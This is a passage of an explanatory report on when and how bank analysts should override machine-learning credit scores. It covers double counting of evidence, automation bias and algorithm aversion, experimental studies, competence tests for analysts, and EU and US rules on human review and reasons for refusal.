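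Few facts in a credit file are as decisive as a broken leg. Losing its main customer raised the courier firm's PD from 3.0% to 9.0%, a likelihood ratio of 3.2. The council's late payment has a ratio of 0.6 at best. That would change the decision for a shop at 10%, but a firm at 20% would only fall to 13%, and the bank would still decline it. An analyst who keeps reversing decisions far from the cut-off because of modest facts is probably giving those facts too much weight.

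### Sound grounds for an override

The most common sound reason is a relevant fact from outside the data, such as the council's late payment under the simpler model. A wrong input is also a sound reason, but the analyst can correct it and rerun the model instead of estimating a likelihood ratio. The analyst should first check whether the error is unique to this applicant. If many firms in the training data also counted insurance payouts as sales, the model learned from figures with the same flaw. Correcting one firm's accounts could then make it look riskier than an identical firm whose accounts nobody checked.

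The third reason is that the applicant is unlike the borrowers in the training data. For example, a firm that rents out bicycles by monthly subscription buys them on credit long before the subscriptions have paid for them, so heavy credit use is normal for it. If only six of the bank's 20,000 past loans went to such firms, the model will base this firm's score mainly on loans to ordinary shops, many of which used their credit lines heavily because they were in trouble. The odds rule helps little here because the starting odds describe a different kind of business.

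Boosted trees produce an exact-looking PD for any set of inputs, even when few past borrowers resembled the applicant. As an input moves beyond the range of the training data, the estimate stops changing. The bank can warn the analyst by showing how many past borrowers resembled the applicant in the inputs that matter most. It should be especially careful if it trained the model on purchased data. The EBA recommends that banks check whether a model performs worse on their own customers when external data represent those customers less well.

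Being unusual doesn't in itself make an applicant safer, so the analyst needs a specific reason to change the PD. Signed subscriptions that cover the loan instalments, for example, would be a reason to lower it. Repayment by all six subscription firms would be weak evidence, because it would happen 53% of the time even with a true PD of 10% (0.9^6). *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers this problem for applicants from groups that are rare in the data. A lender who approves such an applicant against an uncertain prediction may be supplying context that the model lacks. But when a lender refuses one whom the model would accept, the reason could equally be prejudice or a dislike of uncertain predictions. Requiring the lender to give a specific fact helps a reviewer tell these reasons apart.

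### Unsound grounds

Disliking the result is not evidence about the borrower, but it can influence an override by determining who looks for new facts and for how long. An officer who wants to make a loan may keep phoning the owner until something favourable turns up. Almost every firm has some good news, including those that later default, so news found this way has a ratio close to 1. The analyst can ask whether the officer would have looked for and reported the same fact if the model had approved the loan.

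Repeating a listed driver is harder to avoid, because the driver really does matter. The shop's nine years as a customer are good news, but the model has already counted them. Managers at a large US bank may have made this mistake. *Managers versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) examined 37,449 ratings in which they could change the grade from a scorecard. A machine-learning model given the scorecard's grade and other information about the firm correctly predicted the manager's final grade about 96% of the time. Financial figures added 1.8 percentage points to its accuracy, compared with 0.6 for qualitative and categorical information such as the quality of management.

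The scorecard relied largely on financial figures too, so the managers may have been weighing the same numbers again. They may also have been correcting faults in the scorecard, for instance in industries it handled badly. Harding and Vasconcelos did not compare the grades with later defaults, so their results cannot show which explanation is right.

A striking detail can seem more informative than it is. Suppose the officer visits the bicycle shop in February and finds the back room full of unsold bicycles. Most bicycle shops have full stockrooms before the spring, whether or not they later default, so this is little reason to think the shop can't sell its stock. If full stockrooms are equally common among defaulters and good payers, the ratio is 1 and the PD should stay at 10.0%. The officer can quickly check for this error by asking how often a good payer would show the same detail.

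### Why machine learning makes the test harder

An analyst can check a four-line scorecard for double counting by reading it. A machine-learning model may have hundreds of inputs, and the more it uses, the more of the officer's knowledge it will already contain. Suppose 100 facts about a small firm bear on default, and the officer knows 20 of them. If a model uses 30 facts chosen at random, as Kong and colleagues assume in part of their analysis, it will include about six of the officer's 20, leaving about 14 for the officer to add. If it uses 80, it will include about 16, leaving about four.

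You can miss this overlap if the explanation lists only the main drivers. Thirty inputs that each lower the log-odds by 0.02 would have effects too small to list, but together they would lower it by 0.6, slightly more than the council's story would on the simpler model.

The model may also capture the officer's fact indirectly, through other inputs. Transaction data might show one large payment from the council followed by a healthier balance, even if no input is called "late-paying public customer". An analyst who suspects this can remove the payment from the account data, adjust the balance to match and rerun the model. With the richer model, the PD rises from 10.0% to 13.6%, which shows that the score already reflects the money's arrival. When officers often give the same reason, the bank can test whether the model's inputs predict it in past files. If the inputs identify nearly every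 case, the reason adds almost no information.

Because characteristics interact, the same fact can call for different ratios for different applicants. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, the length of a borrower's credit history could raise or lower the risk, depending on how much credit the borrower was using. The traditional scorecard measure, which gives a characteristic one value for everybody, often missed this effect. The council's late payment could work similarly. It is a reassuring explanation from a shop with hundreds of other customers, but it reveals a dangerous dependence if the council provides most of the sales. A bank that assigns one standard ratio to each reason code will therefore be wrong about some borrowers.

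Retraining can make a good reason for an override obsolete. If the two models in the table were last year's version and this year's, an analyst who learned to use 0.6 would now be double counting, even though the story, the evidence and the reason code had not changed. The override can also enter the score. If the new version uses the firm's previous grade as an input, and an analyst improved that grade because of the council's payment, the new score will already reflect the payment through the grade. The EBA gives a related warning that using one model's score as an input to another can create feedback loops.

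The EBA expects model parameters to be generally stable, since credit risk doesn't usually change quickly, and recommends that banks analyse the reasons for frequent updates. Some banks told the EBA that they avoid excessive retraining because the cause of a problem is easier to trace in a stable model. Stability also gives analysts time to learn what a model contains. When a bank introduces a new version, it should tell analysts which common override reasons the model now covers, and check old ratios before carrying them over.

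### When an overlay answers the same news

An analyst can understand the model perfectly and still double count if the bank has applied an overlay after the model ran. Suppose a new payment system delays the bills of every school in the region, and the bank multiplies the odds of default for all school suppliers by 1.25. For a caterer with a PD of 6.0%, this raises the PD to 7.4%, which is still within the cut-off. An analyst then reads about the delays, notices that the caterer supplies schools and multiplies the odds by another 1.25. The PD becomes 9.1%, and the bank declines the loan because it and the analyst both adjusted for the same delays.

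The override should cover only the difference between this caterer and the typical supplier for whom the bank designed the overlay. The analyst can find it by estimating the full effect of the news on the caterer and dividing by 1.25:

| Caterer | Full effect on the odds | Left for the override | Final PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical school supplier | × 1.25 | × 1.0 | 7.4% |
| Sells almost entirely to schools | × 1.5 | × 1.2 | 8.7% |
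| Schools pay in advance | × 1.0 | × 0.8 | 6.0% |

To do this, the analyst needs to see the PD before and after the overlay, and the reason for the overlay. If the form showed only the 7.4%, the figure would appear to come from the model, and an explanation of the model would not include the delays.

The same problem arises when the news improves. Once the schools have paid their bills, the bank removes the overlay and the typical caterer's PD falls back to 6.0%. An analyst who also improves the caterer's rating because its customers have paid would count the good news twice.

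## What people must understand, and how to teach and test it

The analyst can adjust the caterer's score correctly only if someone tells them about the overlay. The modelling team knows why the bank added it, the analyst knows how to read the score, and the loan officer may be the only employee who knows that schools pay this caterer in advance. Nobody needs to know everything about the model, but each person must know enough to do their own task and recognise when to ask a colleague.

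### What each role must know

The EBA's principle that understanding should match the task leaves banks to work out the details. For the bakery's bank, they might look like this:

| Role | What the person must know | A question they should be able to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Which facts the model uses, which it lacks, and what evidence to collect | Does the model use the bicycle shop's account balance? |
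| Credit analyst or approver of overrides | How the model treated this applicant, and whether an overlay applies | What would the shop's PD be if it used 40% of its credit line? |
| Model developer | How the data, labels, constraints and calibration shape the scores | Why do young firms with one missed payment and with three get the same PD? |
| Validator, who checks the developers' work independently | Where the model is weak, and how large its errors are there | For which kinds of firm did the model have too few past loans? |
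| Senior manager | What the bank uses the model for, its main drivers and limits, and how often people override it | What evidence would make us restrict the model or stop using it? |

Banks divide the work in a similar way. In *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, an association of banks told the EBA that its members expect detailed technical knowledge mainly from validators. Senior managers get short summaries and charts, and sometimes a simple decision tree showing what separates high scores from low ones. In a reply with the same title, the French Banking Federation (FBF) distinguished between explanations of the whole model for its owners and explanations of single scores for its users. Some of its members worried that credit officers would not welcome models they found hard to interpret. Others already ran sessions on the behaviour of each model they introduced.

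According to both replies, explanation is needed most when the score conflicts with the expert's own view. That is sound, because double counting is a real danger in such cases. But a bank that explains only surprising scores will miss wrong scores that seem plausible, because analysts have no reason to ask about them.

### Accepting wrong scores and rejecting right ones

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's result without looking for evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject or discount a model's result even when it is better than one's own judgement.

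The outcome of a single loan can't reveal either error, since three in every 100 borrowers with a correct PD of 3% will default. A bank can detect them by taking copies of old files and planting data errors in some, so that it knows which scores are wrong. Suppose four analysts each review 100 such files, of which 20 contain a planted error:

| Analyst | Wrong scores changed (of 20) | Right scores changed (of 80) | Override rate |
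|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 6% |
| B | 18 | 32 | 50% |
| C | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| D | 16 | 4 | 20% |

Analyst A shows automation bias and analyst B shows algorithm aversion. C and D have the same override rate, but D finds most of the errors while C makes both kinds of mistake. A bank that monitored only the override rate would treat C and D alike.

In daily work, automation bias may show up as approvals within seconds, unopened documents, and written reasons that merely repeat the model's main drivers. An analyst with algorithm aversion may keep to a first impression whatever the score, or stop trusting the model after one visible mistake. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, measured how far a prediction moves a person:

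influence = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose an analyst first puts the bicycle shop's PD at 6%, then sees the model's 10% and settles on 7%. The model's influence is (7 − 6) / (10 − 6), or 0.25. Zero means the analyst ignored the model, and one means they adopted its result. A low figure is not a mistake if the analyst has information the model lacks, such as the council's payment notice. If the figure stays low on files where the analyst has no such information, it suggests aversion. A figure near one on files with planted errors suggests automation bias.

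People can make both errors in the same task. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave AI predictions too little weight, partly because they were overconfident in their own information. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. An analyst who behaved like this would neglect the model's evidence on difficult cases and skip the checks on cases that look easy, so they would miss an error planted there.

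The errors may also depend on the applicant. In an experiment by Youngjoo Jung, loan officers who had help from generative AI were more likely to follow its suggestions to approve low-quality loans when the applicant had a male name. An average over all files would hide such a pattern, so a bank should also compare an analyst's errors across groups of applicants.

### Early evidence on explanations and feedback

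Green and Chen's loan experiment compared several ways of presenting a credit prediction. They trained boosted trees on data from the US online lender Lending Club, and recruited 732 people online, most of whom knew little about lending. Each participant estimated the chance of default for 40 borrowers and earned more for accurate estimates. One group had only the borrower's details. The other five groups also saw the model's prediction, in different forms:

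| Condition | What participants saw or did | Reliably better than having no model? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The model's estimate as a number | Yes |
| Default answer | A form already filled in with the model's estimate | Yes |
| Update | Participants made their own estimate, then saw the model's and answered again | Yes, and the best overall |
| Explanation | The estimate, with the inputs that notably raised or lowered it | Yes |
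| Feedback | The estimate, then the loan's actual outcome after each answer | No |

Green and Chen tested an explanation that listed every input that moved the log-odds by more than 0.1. They hoped it would stop people from counting those inputs twice. People who saw the explanation did better than people without a model, but so did people who saw only the number, and making an estimate first worked better than seeing the explanation. A loan officer can learn from such a list that a late payment mattered, but not how much, because an input that added 0.2 is listed the same way as one that added 0.9.

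The failure of feedback is more surprising, because practice with quick results seems like ideal training. It probably failed partly because one loan's outcome is weak evidence of whether the estimate was good. If the model gives a borrower a 10% chance of default and the borrower defaults, the estimate may still have been right, but a participant may conclude that the model failed. Real lenders would also have to wait months or years to learn each loan's outcome.

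In every group, participants were poor at judging both their own accuracy and the model's, and did not adjust their reliance on the model to how well it performed. They were laypeople, so professional analysts might do better. They also had no information about the borrowers beyond what the model had, so the experiment shows how well people use a score but provides little evidence on whether an explanation helps someone who has extra information.

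### Loan professionals and a simpler signal

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested 149 loan officers, underwriters and processors with an average of 12 years' experience. Each participant decided on ten loans under each of five conditions, using simplified versions of real applications, and earned ten cents for every correct decision. A decision was correct if the participant approved a borrower who repaid on time or declined one who did not.

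| What participants saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The model's probability of repayment | 70% |
| Whether that probability was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 67% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and following the model 82%. Showing people the full probability did not significantly improve their accuracy. Showing them a plain yes or no, with the cutoff at 50%, raised accuracy by four percentage points over showing the full probability. The standard error of that gain was 1.7 points, so the true effect is plausibly between about one and seven points.

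Hiding information helped because the participants gave the model too little weight. Someone who saw a 55% chance of repayment might trust their own doubts and decline the loan. The message "above 50%" covers everything from 51% to near certainty, so it sounds stronger than 55%. The threshold mattered because 50% was the point where approving became the better choice under the experiment's rewards. A bank that loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan would use its own cut-off instead.

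Before the participants started, Dreyfuss and Hoong told them what data the model used, how accurate it was and how to interpret its score, and they could reread this at any time. They still relied too heavily on their own reading of the application. A general briefing, which many banks would count as training, was evidently not enough to prevent this.

Without the model, less experienced participants were eight points less accurate, but they gained more from using it and made up about half the difference. A standard test for correlation neglect, the habit of treating overlapping evidence as independent, did not predict who was accurate or who benefited from the model. That result is a reason to test analysts on the bank's own files rather than with abstract probability puzzles.

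The model in this experiment had all the useful information the participants had, so the best strategy was to follow it every time. Overrides are meant for cases where the analyst knows something the model doesn't, and in those cases showing only a yes or no can do harm. With a cut-off of 8%, the bicycle shop at 10% and another firm at 20% would both get a "no". News like the council's late payment would justify approving the first but not the second, and an analyst who saw only the two refusals could not tell them apart. Braghieri (2026), in *Paternalistic Information Design*, reaches a similar conclusion in theory. Simplified information can lead biased people to better decisions, but in some problems, including some in AI-assisted lending, it necessarily sacrifices value. A bank might therefore show loan officers the simple signal and give the full PD to the analysts who decide on overrides.

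Dreyfuss and Hoong also estimated that choosing a different threshold for each person would add another 2.5 points. They designed a follow-up trial to test this on 200 to 300 loan professionals. The first stage is meant to show how each person decides, and the second to compare personal thresholds with common ones (Hoong and Dreyfuss 2025, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, American Economic Association registry number 15758). The registry entry, last updated on 31 May 2025, gives no results, so the 2.5 points remain a prediction.

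### Is understanding enough for sound oversight?

Supervisors hold that people must understand a credit score to override it soundly, because someone who doesn't know what the score contains can't reliably avoid counting the same information twice. Critics reply that people often fail to use explanations well, and that policy relies on abilities human overseers may not have.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own data protection authority, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the common assumption that explanations improve oversight is too optimistic. Explanation tools mostly clarify routine results, according to the EDPS, whereas people are most needed for unusual cases that the system handles badly. A coherent explanation can also make a flawed result look sound. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants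 for described patients. Their choices were significantly less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation.

Expertise may not protect people either. The EDPS also cites a study of 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience.

An overseer also needs more than understanding. The EDPS adopts four conditions from earlier research: a person must have the means to intervene, the relevant information, the authority to override, and intentions that fit the role. At Poland's public employment service, advisers were formally allowed to change an algorithm's classification of job seekers, but heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines made this difficult. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade it, and a better explanation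 would not have given those advisers the authority they lacked.

Even at a well-run bank, human review can fail to work as intended. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some decided without AI, while others received recommendations from either a fair or an unfair system. According to the EDPS, participants were no more likely to follow the fair system's recommendations than the unfair one's, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

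In an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, described in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026), participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000. They often declined to see why the AI rated one borrower riskier than another, although the reason could have revealed an effect of race or gender. They declined most often when their bonus depended on repayment. In Jung's experiment, by contrast, performance pay led loan officers to screen applications more carefully. Performance pay can therefore make people look more or less carefully, and which it does may depend on what they expect to find.

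Explanations can still be useful despite the critics' evidence. The EDPS itself recommends explainable systems and prefers simple, readable models for decisions such as credit scoring. It cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had an incentive to get the answer right. Override work can meet all three conditions if the bank arranges them.

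Defenders of human review can also cite evidence from finance. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study with a large European savings bank, found that giving a banker the final say over AI-generated investment advice did not lower the quality of the advice. This answers the fear that people inevitably spoil good advice, although the study concerns investments and found only that the banker did no harm, not that the advice improved. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment on lending in which loan officers made better decisions when encouraged to question the AI.

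The two sides are partly arguing about different situations. In the experiments by Green and Chen and by Dreyfuss and Hoong, participants had no useful information beyond the model's, so any departure from the model was likely to be a mistake. Supervisors are thinking of an analyst who knows something the model doesn't. A direct test would give analysts files containing one fact the score already reflects and one it doesn't, and show a randomly chosen half of the analysts an explanation of the score. If explanations work as supervisors hope, those analysts should ignore the first fact more often than the others do, while still acting on the second. Until someone runs such a test, a bank has good reason to require understanding, but not much basis for assuming that a training certificate proves it.

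### Training on the bank's own mistakes

The EDPS recommends teaching people how the system works, what they can do when it fails, and what their review is meant to achieve. It also recommends showing them cases in which the system was wrong, because research has found that direct exposure to failures during training can reduce automation bias. That research did not concern credit overrides, but the method would take little effort to try.

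A session built only from failures could lead analysts to trust the model too little, because people tend to forgive a model's mistakes less readily than a colleague's. The bakery's bank might use ten old files. In three, the model is wrong, for instance because an insurance payout was counted as sales. In another three, it looks wrong but is right, as with the bakery whose late payment barely affects its score. The other four are ordinary. The analysts commit to an answer on each file before the trainer reveals what the model did and why.

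Dreyfuss and Hoong conclude from a review of earlier research that training in reasoning mostly fails unless it is very extensive, as in a statistics course, and that any benefits tend to stay within the subject taught. The bank should therefore spend training time on its own model and the reasons its analysts most often give.

Analysts could estimate the PD themselves before they see the score. The EDPS suggests an initial judgement of this kind when time allows, and it produced the best results for Green and Chen. But the analyst may then change the PD without having any new fact. For example, an analyst who estimates 7% from the bicycle shop's accounts and then sees the model's 10% might settle on 8.5%. A safer variant, which nobody appears to have tested on overrides, is for the analyst to write down the relevant facts first, then look at the score and explanation and cross out each fact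 that the score already includes.

### A competence test for people who override

The bank can test the skill directly before it lets anyone change a score. The test below has three parts. One of them, planted errors, is an established practice in security screening. The other two are proposals based on the kinds of mistake described so far.

**Predict the model's response.** Candidates receive the bicycle shop's file, with its PD of 10.0% and its explanations, and say which rating grade the model would give after a change. They can't rerun the model. Good questions have wrong answers that reveal a particular misunderstanding:

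| Change to the shop's inputs | Model's answer | What a wrong answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-line use rises from 85% to 95% | 10.0%, grade 7 | A higher PD means the candidate thinks more use always adds risk |
| Credit-line use falls to 40% | 3.9%, grade 4 | Grade 5 means the candidate subtracted the Shapley value |
| Credit-line use falls to 40% and enquiries fall to one | 2.9%, grade 4 | A better grade than 4 means the candidate added two separate effects |

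For the last question, the bank should also accept "I would have to rerun the model", since an analyst who knows the limits of an explanation is safer than one who guesses well. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) studies people who read more into explanations of credit scores than the explanations support, and uses conversational guidance to correct them. The bank can test for the same mistake by asking whether the shop would become a safer borrower if its owner stopped applying for credit elsewhere. The right answer is that you can't tell from the explanation, because it doesn't show what causes default.

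**Finding planted errors.** Airport X-ray screeners are shown images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and told immediately whether they caught each one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends this method, called Threat Image Projection, to keep people alert when real failures are rare. Planted errors also give faster and clearer feedback than loan outcomes do. A bank could add a duplicate enquiry to one file, enter a turnover given in thousands of euros as if it were in euros in another, and leave most files untouched to identify people who change everything. It should use copies of closed cases so that the planted errors don't affect decisions about real applicants.

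The model's apparent confidence should also vary. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, a 2025 loan-approval experiment, combined correct and wrong AI advice with high and low confidence. A bank that copies this design can find out whether an analyst misses errors mainly when the model seems sure. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants decided on each loan alone and then again with advice. Adding this step would also let the bank measure how much the model influences each analyst.

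**Name what the model lacks.** Candidates read a set of facts about an applicant and sort them by whether the score already reflects them. For the bicycle shop, scored by the simpler of its two models, the answers would be:

| Fact | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| The shop has been a customer for nine years | Already in the score |
| The council paid three months late and has now paid | Outside the score, and a reason to lower the PD |
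| The stockroom is full in February | Outside the score, but equally common among good payers |

The second answer changes if the bank adopts the richer model that tracks the account balance, so the bank should repeat this part of the test with each new model version.

The bank should apply a pass mark cautiously, because a test with few planted errors measures skill imprecisely. An analyst who finds 16 of 20 errors has a success rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. The bank should combine results from several rounds before it withdraws someone's right to override, and give the analyst more practice in the meantime. It should also set a separate limit on how many correct scores a candidate may change, because otherwise analyst B in the earlier table would pass easily.

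Nobody has yet shown that people who pass such a test make better overrides on real loans. A bank with enough analysts can at least check whether its training improves test results by training a randomly chosen half first and then testing everyone. Staff numbers are a simple way to split the group. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, a registered trial planned to run until September 2026, assigned an AI assistant to loan officers with odd staff numbers. If the trained half finds more planted errors without changing more correct scores, the bank can train the rest. If the trained half only changes more scores, the training has made analysts more suspicious but no more accurate.

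## Equal treatment, reasons for refusal and the right to human review

An analyst who passes every competence test can still treat an applicant badly. The bank may refuse a loan without giving the real reason, or look for favourable information about some applicants and not others. The capital rules give applicants little protection because they exist to keep banks sound, so applicants have to rely on data protection, consumer credit and anti-discrimination law.

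Applicants' rights depend on who is borrowing and why. If the bicycle shop is a limited company, none of the EU rights in this table covers its loan. If the owner trades as an individual, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies but the Consumer Credit Directive does not, because the loan is for a business.

| Rule | Who it protects | When it applies | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
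| GDPR, Article 22 | Individuals, including sole traders | A significant decision rests solely on automated processing | In force since May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Consumers | A credit assessment involves automated processing | Applies from 20 November 2026, through national laws |
| AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Individuals | An AI system evaluates their creditworthiness | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
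| Regulation B (US) | Consumers and businesses | A lender refuses credit | In force, with the duty to give reasons intact |

### When a signature is not a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. The regulation's introduction uses the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the lender relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

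In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered who makes the decision when one company calculates a credit score and another grants the loan. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that if a lender draws strongly on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise the woman could have been left without an explanation of her score, because the bureau would have had no duty to give one and the lender generally wouldn't know how the bureau had calculated it.

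The judgment's section on automated decisions does not set a minimum for how much work a human must do. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, however, a token check does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

This creates a difficulty for a bank that follows its supervisor's advice to keep overrides exceptional. Suppose 200 of 1,000 sole traders have a PD above the cut-off, and analysts approve ten of them after a review. Overrides affect only 1% of all applicants, but the bank still refuses 95% of those above the cut-off. A refused applicant could argue that the decision was based on the score and that the analyst's sign-off was a formality.

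The 95% agreement rate doesn't settle whether the refusals were automated decisions, because the analysts may have read all 200 files and agreed with the model on 190. The bank would need records to show that they read the files, such as which documents they opened and what they looked for. Without such records, it would be safer for the bank to treat the refusals as automated decisions and provide the safeguards that Article 22 requires.

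### An explanation the applicant can use

The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know how the lender reached it. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which carried out the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it gave her suggested that she was creditworthy, although its assessment had apparently found the opposite. The company declined to say more, citing trade secrecy.

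An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The CJEU instead held that she had a right to a concise, understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard, and a company must explain even a complicated model. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

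The judgment also suggests that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. A bank could tell the owner of the bicycle shop, "With two recent credit enquiries instead of four, we would have approved the loan."

The GDPR guarantees an explanation of the score only for decisions based solely on automated processing. An applicant whose file an analyst genuinely reviewed may therefore have a weaker claim to an explanation than one who was refused automatically.

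### The new right for consumers

*Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, largely closes this gap for consumers. It gives them a right to human intervention whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a person made the final decision.

Suppose an employee of the bakery applies for a €9,000 loan to buy a car. The model would approve it, but a loan officer refuses. The bank must tell her promptly that it has refused, that it used automated processing, and how she can contest the decision. She can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, put her case, and request a review of the assessment and the decision. The directive's introduction, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, adds that the explanation should include the main variables and that the review need not result in a loan.

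The bank should let the reviewer see the whole file and change both the PD and the decision, because confirming only that the software applied the cut-off correctly would not be a review of the assessment. The reviewer must also understand how the model scored this applicant to explain the result to her and tell whether her reply contains anything new. The directive requires lenders to show that relevant staff have adequate knowledge and competence, but its main provision on human review sets no separate standard for reviewers.

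The directive also bars reviewers from using health data or information from social networks in a consumer's credit assessment. It does not cover business loans, so it would not prevent the bank from considering the hospital letter that explained the bakery's late payment, but the bank would still need a valid ground under the GDPR, such as the owner's explicit consent. If the bakery's employee had missed a payment because she was in hospital, the bank could not use such a letter in her assessment. It could instead check whether her account held enough money on the due date, which would support much the same conclusion without recording her illness.

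Consumers in different countries may not get these rights at the same time, because each member state must write the directive into its own law. According to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026), Ireland's rules took effect on 20 November 2026, the date the directive sets. Loyens & Loeff's *Status CCD II* (2026) reports that the Dutch implementing act was still in the final stages of approval at the end of October.

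Germany's rules, which also took effect on 20 November, address the reviewer's incentives. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026) explains that lenders may not tie the pay of staff who assess creditworthiness to the number or share of applications they approve. A separate regulation on what these staff must know was still a draft in mid-November. German law now prohibits credit scores based on a person's age, sex, name, address or bank account payments, although it is unclear how far this covers a bank's own models. Where it does, the bank should check whether an analyst who adjusts a score because of account payments is reintroducing information the law excludes.

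### What the AI Act will add

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or reverse a result. Article 26 requires the lender to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

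These articles describe real human review more fully than the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive does. An analyst who understands the score but needs a sales manager's permission to change it lacks authority. A manager who can reverse any decision but can't interpret the explanation lacks competence. Someone who has both but only 90 seconds for each file lacks support.

Lenders do not have to meet these duties yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them shortly before they were due to begin. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision, is in another chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only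 high-risk systems, and the European Union's *Article 113*, which sets the Act's timetable, delays the rules that define those systems until December 2027. Lenders therefore can't be certain whether the right already exists. A lender that gives applicants the explanation required by the Consumer Credit Directive will probably meet most of Article 86's requirements.

The Act already imposes a weaker duty on staff knowledge. Since February 2025, firms that use AI have had to address their employees' AI literacy. They originally had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but the Omnibus now requires them to take measures that support it. White & Case concludes that firms now face less risk if an individual employee falls short. Proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation in August 2026.

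### Giving the actual reason in the United States

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific reasons or explain how to obtain them. The regulation covers business loans too, though the procedure depends on the firm's revenue. Saying that the applicant failed to achieve a qualifying score isn't enough, according to the wording reproduced by BankersOnline.

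The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. When a model and a person both play a part, the right reasons depend on where the application failed:

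| What happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The score failed and the lender refused | Factors in the score |
| The score passed but a person refused | Factors the person reviewed |
| The score fell in a grey band and a person refused | Both |

The second row covers high-side overrides. Suppose the courier firm that is losing its main customer is in the United States. Its model score is high enough for approval, but an officer refuses the loan because the firm is losing that customer. The bank's software then writes the refusal letter and inserts the model's most unfavourable driver, the firm's two years in business, as the reason.

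The letter is wrong, even though the explanation tool correctly identified the driver. The firm passed the model despite its age, but the officer refused it because of the lost contract. An owner who believes the letter may wait a year before applying again. If the letter gave the actual reason, "loss of a major customer", the owner could reply at once with a contract from a new customer. Automatic reasons can also hide bad overrides, because an officer who refused the firm out of prejudice would have sent the same letter.

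An input override makes it less obvious which reason to give for a refusal. In the courier's override record, the analyst reduced the firm's monthly receipts and the model then declined the loan. The commentary does not address this case. "Monthly receipts" would name a factor in the score but puzzle an owner whose receipts have not fallen. "Expected loss of a major customer" describes what the analyst considered and is the safer choice.

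When the score alone leads to a refusal, the lender still has to choose whom to compare the applicant with to identify the reasons. The CFPB accepts a comparison with the average applicant or with applicants who only just passed. The two can produce different reasons, as they would for the bicycle shop. A lender should choose one method in advance and use it for everyone, so that nobody can pick the more convenient list of reasons.

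Recent changes have left these duties in place. In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular explaining that a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. It withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), and also withdrew a 2023 circular on the use of sample forms (Forvis Mazars, 2025). The circulars interpreted the regulation, so withdrawing them did not repeal it. The CFPB amended the regulation itself in April 2026, but none of the three key changes described in Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns the reasons for refusal.

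### Unequal overrides of equal scores

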